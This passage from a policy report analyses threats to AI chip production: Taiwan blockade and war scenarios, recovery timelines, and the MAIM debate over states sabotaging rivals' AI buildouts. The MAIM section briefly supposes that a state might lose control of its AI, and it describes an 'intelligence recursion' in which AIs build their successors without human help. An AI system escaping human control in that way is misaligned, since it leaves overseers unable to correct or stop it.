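Full substitution has usually taken longer than that. Korean chipmakers needed months to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and buyers in Asia took up to four and a half months to make the United States their main source of helium. More than three years after China's first controls, the rest of the world still makes very little gallium. Fabs kept running because supply never stopped completely and they could outbid other users for what remained. In a longer shortage, they would probably use the material for AI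 chips first, since those earn the most.

A complete loss of Japanese EUV photoresist would be much worse. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so fabs can't stockpile years of it, and few companies elsewhere know how to make it. Leading-edge production might stop within a few months, and replacing the supply could take years. Losing access to spare parts for EUV machines is a similar danger, because many of them come only from ASML and its suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands have little reason to cut off Taiwan or South Korea, but an earthquake or a war could also interrupt these supplies. China has more reason to withhold materials, but withholding the ones it controls would mostly slow construction of new fabs.

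## What would a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it do to supply?

A war over Taiwan could do far more damage than any ban on materials, because most AI chips are made there. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks war is probably not imminent but the risk is rising.

### How much comes from Taiwan?

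Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to 97%, mostly because they count different things. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) collects many of the official and industry figures. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and several of his numbers come from ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute.

| What the figure counts | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for the most advanced logic, 2024 | 62% | Bloomberg Economics |
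| Capacity at 6 nm and below, 2029 forecast | 61% | ITRI |
| Capacity at 16 nm and below, 2030 forecast | 56%, down from 68% in 2021 | TrendForce |
| Foundry output, 2025 | 79% | ITRI |
| Packaging and testing of all chips, 2025 | 48% | ITRI |
| TSMC's advanced packaging plants, December 2025 | All of them | Tung |

The capacity figures include fabs where Intel makes its own processors and Samsung makes phone chips. Those fabs make few AI accelerators, so Taiwan's share of accelerator production is higher than its share of capacity. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) reported in April that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, and Tung estimates that more than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan. The main AI chips made elsewhere are Huawei's and the 4 nm dies that TSMC makes in Arizona. TSMC has no advanced packaging plant in Arizona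 yet, so even those dies may have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged into accelerators.

In 2026, probably about nine in ten accelerators needed Taiwan for their logic dies, their packaging or both. Rubin depended completely on Taiwan, because TSMC's first 3 nm fab abroad doesn't start production until 2027.

HBM comes mainly from South Korea, but a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would still put some of the supply at risk. Micron uses Taiwan as a core base for its HBM, and TSMC makes logic dies that go at the bottom of HBM stacks.

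### A quarantine or a blockade

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships, claiming to enforce Chinese law. A blockade is an act of war, as the retired US admiral Scott Swift explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

A quarantine might mostly change who gets the chips. Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances, so Beijing would have a reason to let some trade continue and could choose which customers get them. Exporters could also send chips by air if planes were still flying. The roughly 400,000 wafers that the largest American AI chip designers used in 2025 weighed about 50 tonnes, less than one large cargo plane can carry.

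Fuel is a much bigger problem. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025), and planes can't carry enough gas and coal to run an industrial economy. Commercial ships might stop coming before any fighting began. Shipping experts told the Washington think tank CSIS that shipping lines would obey Chinese notices to stay away.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS ran to study a blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In 21 games, the staff set how far each side would go, from boarding ships to all-out conventional war, and played through 20 weeks. In the other five, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, decided when to escalate. For each week, a model calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and industry.

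CSIS also calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Natural gas ran out in about ten days. By week nine the coal was gone too, and electricity had fallen to 20% of its normal level. The model protects chipmaking at the expense of other industries, but only up to a point:

- When electricity falls to 40% of normal, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their supply.
- When it falls to 20%, they keep only 8% of their supply, and nearly all production stops.

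Preparation made a large difference in the war games. With two more weeks of fuel in storage and a rationing plan ready, electricity was still at 80% in week eight. But Taiwan's last nuclear plant was running in the games. Taiwan shut it in May 2025, which removed about 6% of its generating capacity.

In most of the games, Taiwan was not completely cut off. When Taiwan fought without US forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading there. In one game where the United States escorted convoys but didn't attack the mainland, electricity fell as low as 35% and recovered within 20 weeks, but over a hundred merchant ships were lost. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China.

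The effect on AI chip supply would last longer than the blockade. Suppose the fabs stop in week 9 and the blockade ends in week 20. New wafers take about half a year to become accelerators, so if the half-finished ones are ruined, the gap in accelerator production would be about 37 weeks. The gap would be shorter if the fabs could save some of those wafers.

### Invasion

An invasion would probably stop the fabs even if no missile hit them. Bloomberg Economics expects China to launch cyberattacks and cut undersea cables, which could leave fabs without power and water, and engineers may not want to work during a siege. The electricity grid is an easy target. In CSIS's model, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of capacity and Taiwan can repair 1,738 megawatts a week, so about 210 tons a week would remove capacity as fast as Taiwan could restore it.

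Most of CSIS's earlier war games about an invasion set in 2026 covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. They dealt with ships, aircraft and troops, so they don't help much in estimating how many fabs would survive.

EUV lithography machines would be the hardest equipment to replace. If half of the world's roughly 300 machines are in Taiwan, which is a guess, replacing them would take every one ASML plans to build in 2026 and 2027.

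### Fabs captured intact

China might instead take over fabs that still worked. Bloomberg Economics notes that the US could then extend its export controls to the island. The fabs would lose American software and spare parts, as well as ASML's engineers and Japanese photoresist if US allies joined in.

Public estimates of how long the fabs could keep running are hard to find. Without photoresist, the leading-edge lines might run for a few months at best. Production on TSMC's original 7 nm process would probably continue longer because it doesn't use EUV. Huawei has designs for that process from its earlier purchases.

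Capturing memory fabs could be more valuable to China than capturing logic fabs, because HBM is what Huawei lacks most, and Micron has fabs in Taiwan. Those fabs would also need foreign parts, though Chinese suppliers might replace more of them than they could for 3 nm logic. In the long run, TSMC's process recipes and any engineers who stayed could help China's own chipmakers more than the machines would.

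The rest of the world, including Nvidia and its customers, would lose Taiwan's chip supply whether the fabs were captured, damaged or idle.

### What the economic estimates assume

Bloomberg Economics first estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. In February 2026 it raised this to $10.6 trillion. As a share of world output, the loss actually became slightly smaller:

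| First-year loss of GDP | War, 2024 estimate | War, 2026 estimate | Year-long blockade, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 16.7% | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The war estimate combines lost chips, lost trade and a fall in financial markets. It assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops and that China stops exporting chips. Production of advanced electronics outside China then falls by 75%. In the model, factories cannot do without chips, so a factory with 60% fewer chips makes 60% fewer products.

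The model leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and includes only a limited stock market shock, although share prices now depend heavily on AI. These assumptions lower the estimated losses. It also assumes a year-long war, which raises them, while Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible. The 40% loss for Taiwan is based on other modern wars, not on the model.

Other estimates vary widely. Vision of Humanity puts the first-year cost of a blockade at 2.8% of world output, about half of Bloomberg's figure, even though it expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40%. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* cites a confidential 2022 industry report that put the US loss from a cut-off of Taiwanese chips at 11%. These figures help show how badly governments would want to avoid a war, but they understate the damage to AI, because an economy that shrinks by a tenth could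 still lose nine tenths of its new accelerators.

### Why earthquakes are a poor guide to war

TSMC restarts quickly after short stoppages. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, the company said more than 70% of its tools were working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The earthquake cost it about NT$3 billion ($90 million), and it expected to make up most of the lost production that quarter. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), less than 1% of its revenue for the quarter.

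In 2024 the power stayed on, the buildings were undamaged and every EUV machine survived. Engineers could get to work, and suppliers could send whatever was missing. A war could remove all of these advantages at once. Bloomberg Economics thinks that even if a blockade left the fabs undamaged but idle, exports could take months to restart.

### How long would it take to catch up?

Suppose a war removes a fraction *f* of world capacity. The remaining 1 − *f* has to multiply by 1/(1 − *f*) to get back to the old level, which takes:

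number of doublings = log₂(1/(1 − f))

Supply would need to double once to recover from a loss of half, and 3.3 times to recover from a loss of 90%. If volume grows by a factor of 1.65 each year, as Dean forecast for AI chips before 2028, each doubling takes about 17 months.

| Growth in volume per year | Lose 50% | Lose 62% | Lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12 months | 17 months | 40 months |
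| 1.65 | 17 months | 23 months | 55 months |
| 1.25 | 37 months | 52 months | 124 months |

The 62% column is for advanced logic chips in general, and the 90% column is closer to the loss of AI accelerators. Neither column includes the time spent fighting, which would be additional.

The industry would also never make up the delay. If volume grows 1.65 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes 13.8 years. Losing 90% of volume along the way would extend that to about 18.4 years.

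The formula stops working if the growth rate falls. At 1.25 times a year, recovering from a 90% loss would take over ten years, and there are good reasons to expect slower growth after a war. Taiwan has nearly 7,000 of TSMC's research staff, and Tung says that overseas fabs depend heavily on methods developed there. Investors might also become less willing to fund AI. Even if growth didn't slow, a 50% loss would be hard to make up in 17 months, because a fab takes three to five years to reach full output unless construction has already started.

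But recovery could be faster than the formula suggests. ASML doesn't build its machines in Taiwan, so it could keep making as many as before if its suppliers could still deliver. Those machines would all go to a much smaller group of fabs, so capacity there could grow faster in percentage terms. Governments would probably also pay for emergency construction.

AI companies could also take wafers from other chip buyers. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's 3 to 5 nm foundry wafers, nearly all in Taiwan, so a war might remove around 85% of the supply. The remaining 15% would be roughly 42,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the largest American AI chip designers used in 2025, so in principle it could meet their needs at that year's level. But moving Nvidia's designs to Samsung's or Intel's processes could take a year or more, and Nvidia would then have to find someone to package the chips.

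### The plants outside Taiwan

Most of the new capacity abroad is in the United States. The dates and volumes below come mainly from Tung, updated with TSMC's later announcements.

| Plant | Processes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm, then 3 nm and 2 nm | 4 nm since late 2024, 3 nm due in the third quarter of 2027, 2 nm around 2030 |
| TSMC, Japan | 12–28 nm, then 3 nm | First fab running, with capacity for about 55,000 wafers a month; second due in 2027 |
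| TSMC, Germany | 12–28 nm | 40,000 wafers a month, starting in late 2027 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2–4 nm | Planned as the main site for Samsung's 2 nm capacity |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, its 2 nm class | In volume production |
| Intel, Ireland | 3 nm class | In volume production since late 2025 |

The German fab and the first Japanese one can't help much with AI accelerators, because their processes are too old. The date for Japan's second fab looks optimistic. Tung describes it in one place as a 3 nm fab and in another as a 6–7 nm one, and TSMC didn't list it among its new 3 nm fabs until July 2026.

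Samsung is the most obvious alternative to TSMC. Zeng reports that Samsung's 2 nm yields are gradually improving, and that it has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla and orders for Nvidia's Groq 3 inference chip. Making a large accelerator like Rubin would be harder. Intel's 18A fabs offer less for now, because they mostly make Intel's own processors.

These plants won't reduce Taiwan's share quickly. The Taipei Times (2023) reported a TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity at 7 nm and below would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026. ITRI forecasts an only slightly lower share for 2029, 61% at 6 nm and below, but it assumes that every company keeps to its announced schedule, and Intel and Samsung have already changed some of theirs.

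Arizona could still become important for AI. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the United States to have 15% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2030. If TSMC's plans roughly double the world's leading-edge supply by then, Arizona would make about 80,000 wafers a month, more than twice what AI used in 2025. If all of those wafers went to AI, they might cover 40% of its needs in 2030.

Packaging is the biggest gap. TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona but was still seeking permits for the first, according to Tung's June 2026 edition. DIGITIMES reports that other packaging companies are adding advanced capacity in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia.

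Under the earlier forecasts for the end of 2027, a war would remove 92% of CoWoS-like capacity if only Amkor's lines are outside Taiwan. Recovering would take 3.7 doublings of the remaining capacity, or nearly four years if it doubled every year, as packaging capacity did from 2023 to 2026. Intel's EMIB lines would shorten this, though designers would have to adapt their packages to use them. For the next few years, a packaging plant outside Taiwan would protect the supply of AI chips more than another fab would.

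### Would moving fabs make war more likely?

Some people in Taiwan and abroad worry that the new fabs in Arizona make the island less safe. Their argument, known as the silicon shield, is that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips, and that China holds back because it needs them too. Each new fab would weaken the United States' reason to defend Taiwan, and perhaps China's reason to hold back.

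The planned moves out of Taiwan are probably too small to matter much. The ministry expects Taiwan to keep 80% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2036. Taiwanese officials have a political reason to stress how much will stay, but TSMC's investment plans also suggest that most of it will, and the company still introduces each new process in Taiwan first.

Chips are also probably not the main deterrent to an attack. Bloomberg Economics thinks that Beijing would be most likely to attack if it believed Taiwan was about to separate for good, and that it holds back for fear that an invasion would fail. Neither depends on where TSMC builds its fabs. China would also lose its trade with the United States in a war, even if every leading-edge fab were in Arizona.

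Other countries' dependence on Taiwan can weaken its position during a blockade. CSIS warns that they might press Taiwan to submit so that normal trade could restart. Governments with another source of chips could wait longer for trade to resume.

The strongest reason for concern is that US support for Taiwan is already uncertain. President Trump has questioned whether it makes sense to defend the island, and the US might care less about Taiwan if it no longer needed Taiwanese chips. Nobody can measure this effect, and Swift points out that strategists often credit their own policies when no attack has happened. Moving 15–20% of TSMC's capacity probably reduces the losses from a war by more than it raises the chance of one, but that could change if most of the capacity moved.

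## Would a rival state sabotage a large buildout, and how much could it delay?

A state that wants to slow a rival's chip production without fighting a war could try sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects in this way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument goes roughly like this:

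1. A state that gets far enough ahead in AI could dominate the others. The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might invent weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence.
2. Rivals will see this coming. They will fear that the leading state succeeds, or that it loses control of its AI.
3. Leading AI projects need huge, visible data centres and fragile supply chains, so rivals can disable them.
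4. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage and carry it out if necessary. Knowing this, states won't race for dominance.

The first premise depends on one state getting far ahead of its rivals in AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt this will happen. They estimate that China is about six months behind the United States and think it could steal American models to keep up.

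That objection is weaker for a chip buildout, because running a stolen model still requires chips, and Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If American companies got access to many times more chips, China couldn't close the gap by stealing models.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues list a state's possible responses to a rival's AI project in order of escalation. The state starts by spying on the project. If it objects to what it finds, it can move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to negotiate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts destroying data centres or chip supply chains among the most extreme steps.

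The lower steps work by denial, making the project likely to fail, while threats against other assets work by punishment, making a state regret the project even if it succeeds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that denial is too weak, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and a delay of a few months won't deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. A rival would then have to threaten punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

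MIRI's author has also seen this in war games about AI. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He admits the sample is limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it only causes delay, because a state that races anyway has to spend money and time on protection, and rivals learn a lot about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

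### What changes with factories

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have AI research in mind. They most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help. Critics worry that this could produce a decisive lead within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say in most projections it would take months to years.

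A factory buildout would give a rival state years of warning, because a fab takes three to five years to reach full output and a thousandfold increase would take many generations of fabs. Construction sites are also hard to hide. For example, Epoch AI could estimate the power needs of Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images alone.

For this reason MIRI suggests moving the red line, the activity that would trigger a response, earlier, to advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but a line drawn that early would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

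But a fab reveals little about its owner's intentions. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. States can also underestimate a rival's progress, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold argues that new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much as chips and data centres.

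During a long buildout, false alarms are probably a bigger danger than a rival failing to notice it. A rival can't easily miss dozens of fabs, but it can misjudge what the chips are for, because the same production lines also make processors for phones and ordinary servers.

A rival would also have no obvious moment to act. A new fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month would add about a tenth to the 2025 supply of leading-edge wafers, and the next would add a smaller share. Increases that small would hardly justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this gradual expansion salami slicing and see it as a serious weakness of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence itself to arrive in many small, uneven steps.

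Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. No state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. That is a fair point about an attack that everyone would recognise as hostile, but building one more chip factory is a normal commercial activity, so a vague threat against it would be harder to believe.

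A large buildout also has more targets. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 plants at once, so losing one would remove only a small part of the expansion. But every new leading-edge fab depends on a few suppliers that nobody can replace quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". They don't show how they got that range, but it seems reasonable given how long new suppliers take to get started.

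### Would a state take the risk?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if either could, it would have to start a war based on uncertain intelligence. The researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

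*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that looks as harmless as a rival's data centres. It makes an exception for an evident intelligence explosion, when a government might accept the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. A fab looks even more harmless than a data centre, and its chips are years away from any dangerous use.

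A cyberattack may not be a safe alternative. Wildeford and Delaney point out that US policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, they say, would make states nervous even if nobody had published a theory of deterrence. They also expect attitudes to change, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did. Both replies are stronger for a superintelligence project near completion than for the early years of a factory programme.

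Critics say that a state can't deter anyone if the victim doesn't know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, less convincingly, that sabotage can discourage a project whoever carries it out. But they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack can't do that because the victim may take it for an accident or blame the wrong country.

China has another reason not to attack chip production, because the supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as well as Taiwan and the United States, and an attack could bring several American allies into the conflict. An attack would also hurt China, because its fabs still depend on foreign chipmaking equipment. The more of that equipment China can replace with its own, or loses to export controls, the less an attack on the equipment makers would hurt it.

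The United States has little need to sabotage Chinese fabs while it can limit their access to equipment by law. Russia may have a stronger motive than the United States or China, because it can't compete in AI and has a smaller AI industry to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this possibility, as does Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

Delaney has put numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker:

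- 70% that China would expect a superintelligent United States to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that China would then act, delaying American AI by at least six months
- 60% that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes that delay, so by his definitions the chance of it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives in. These are one person's guesses, and they cover AI development in general. The chance of a six-month delay to world chip production is probably lower, since China would need to act earlier and against more countries.

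### What past attacks achieved

There is no known case of a state sabotaging a leading-edge fab. The closest cases are attacks on other targets, thefts and an accident.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI estimates that it damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Estimates of the delay go up to about two years, though sceptics point out that enrichment recovered quickly.

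In August 2018 malware stopped several TSMC fabs. It got in while staff were installing software for a new tool, and it doesn't seem to have been a deliberate attack on the company. About 80% of the affected tools were working again within two days. TSMC expected the stoppage to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%.

States that steal chip technology want to catch up, so they usually have no reason to sabotage production. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* describes more than a decade of Chinese attempts to get ASML's EUV technology, and says the prototype in Shenzhen used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. The Dutch defence minister has also accused China of cyber espionage against ASML, according to ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage*. Theft can cost a company sales, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines the company makes. If it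 helps a second supplier start, world output could rise.

The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are the best recent example of physical damage. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all three went offline, disrupting banking and payments. Amazon said the Bahrain drone had landed near its facility (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

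The Amazon data centers suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from firefighting did further harm. Iran later hit the sites again. Amazon said on its status page that repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

| Case | Apparent purpose | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | Slow Iran's nuclear programme | About 11% of centrifuges within reach | Disputed, up to about two years |
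| TSMC malware, 2018 | None, an accident | About 3% of a quarter's revenue | A few days |
| Theft of EUV secrets | Help China build its own machines | Lost secrets | None known for ASML |
| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Find out their military role, according to Iran | Three sites offline | Months for those sites |

The Gulf attacks show that a state will hit commercial data centres once a war has started. They are much weaker evidence about peacetime, because the United States was already bombing Iran and the sites mainly provided ordinary cloud services. The attacks had no visible effect on chip output, since Amazon can buy new servers from factories thousands of kilometres away.

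### Lost chips and slower growth

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* restates the case for MAIM partly in terms of AI infrastructure that takes a long time to replace. Chips can be replaced quickly as long as the fabs keep running. The world had about 21 million H100e installed at the end of 2025, and sales were on course for 36 million in 2026. If all the installed chips had stopped working at the start of 2026, the industry would have replaced their computing power in about eight months. Buildings and power connections could take longer to replace.

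Damage to fabs matters more. If chip volume grows 1.65 times a year, a one-off loss of 10% of output delays every later target by about two and a half months, and a loss of 30% delays them by about eight and a half months.

Losing a toolmaker is different because it reduces growth. The fabs that already exist can keep working for as long as they have spare parts, but companies can't equip new ones. If growth falls from *g* to *h* for *T* years and then returns to its old rate, the delay is:

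delay = T × (1 − ln(h) / ln(g))

Suppose AI chip output grows by a factor of 1.25 a year for three years instead of 1.65. The delay is then 3 × (1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.50) years, or about 20 months, where 0.22 and 0.50 are the natural logarithms of 1.25 and 1.65. An attacker would have to destroy 57% of the world's output at once to cause the same delay.

| What happens | Delay to later targets |
|---|---|
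| One-off loss of 10% of output | 2.5 months |
| One-off loss of 30% of output | 8.5 months |
| Growth of 1.25 instead of 1.65 for three years | 20 months |
| No growth for three years | 36 months |

The formula probably overstates the delay. While toolmakers recovered, chipmakers could finish clean rooms and train staff, then install machines quickly once deliveries resumed. They could also upgrade the machines they already had. But much of the knowledge at these suppliers exists only in the heads of experienced staff, so a supplier might need longer than three years to get back to its old pace.

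If growth never recovered, a thousandfold increase in volume would take 31 years instead of about 14. Growth would stay that slow only if rivals kept up the sabotage for decades or investors gave up on building. Investors might well become more cautious after one serious attack, even if it did little physical damage.

### Hardening and dispersal

Companies could protect their sites or spread them out, but this is expensive for data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest ones produce too much heat to go underground easily, and any time spent on protection slows the project. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival could also attack while a company was still building a shelter.

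Wildeford and Delaney think developers could instead divide training among many places. That helps only if the attacker can't reach enough of them at once. Amazon had divided its Emirates region into three zones so that customers could switch if one failed, but the drone strikes significantly impaired two, according to *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (Moho Amer, 2026). Christian explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) that the usual backup arrangements failed because the strikes damaged several sites at the same time.

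Spare fabs would be cheap compared with data centres. Fabs cost $3–10 billion for each gigawatt of annual chip output, so 20% extra capacity would cost $0.6–2 billion per gigawatt, or 1–4% of the $50 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of data centres. But spare fabs need extra machines from the same few toolmakers, and staff at each new site would have to learn to run the process. Dispersing the toolmakers would be even harder, because they would have to divide small groups of experts between sites or train more.

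Strategists disagree about whether protecting AI projects from sabotage is a good idea. The MAIM proposal would keep projects vulnerable, because neither side then needs to rush. It also includes building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that a supporter of MAIM might leave some room for foreign spies and hackers, since otherwise a worried rival could go straight to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes is left, which makes the standoff dangerously unstable.

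Mazarr instead recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can hope to succeed with a first strike. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning the race.

Mazarr has the better case on chip factories. Backup suppliers and stocks of spare parts protect against earthquakes, accidental malware and shortages as well as sabotage, so chipmakers should want them whatever they think about superintelligence. Making a factory more resilient is also less likely to alarm a rival than building a secret underground data centre.

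### Agreements to prevent sabotage

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help officials who have to decide quickly whether a rival caused an unexplained failure at a fab or data centre, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

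Mazarr would go further and have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he accepts that trust is too low for such promises to solve the problem alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a large American lead could create fears that tempt adversaries into preventive conflict. By contrast, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on threats. It recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure, with a short public statement and a more detailed classified policy.

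Other proposals would limit computing power and verify the limits. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, but they think states will accept such measures only under the threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't yet see. This is less of a problem for factories, which other countries can already watch from space. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an international organisation to control computing resources, backed by a shared form of MAIM.

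An essay from NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that this kind of arms control is unlikely to suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology that inspectors can't count and cap like missiles. It also argues that China would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while it caught up.

Inspectors could count wafers, but a limit on wafers would still let computing power grow as chips improved. If each unit of silicon kept getting 1.35 times faster every year, the computing power sold annually would double about every 2.3 years, even with wafer output held constant. A limit on computing power would prevent this, but inspectors would have to test each new chip design.

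Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's high estimate of chip smuggling into China is more than five times its low estimate. An agreement would be easier to verify if inspectors counted chips at the few sites that make and package them, before the chips go to thousands of buyers.
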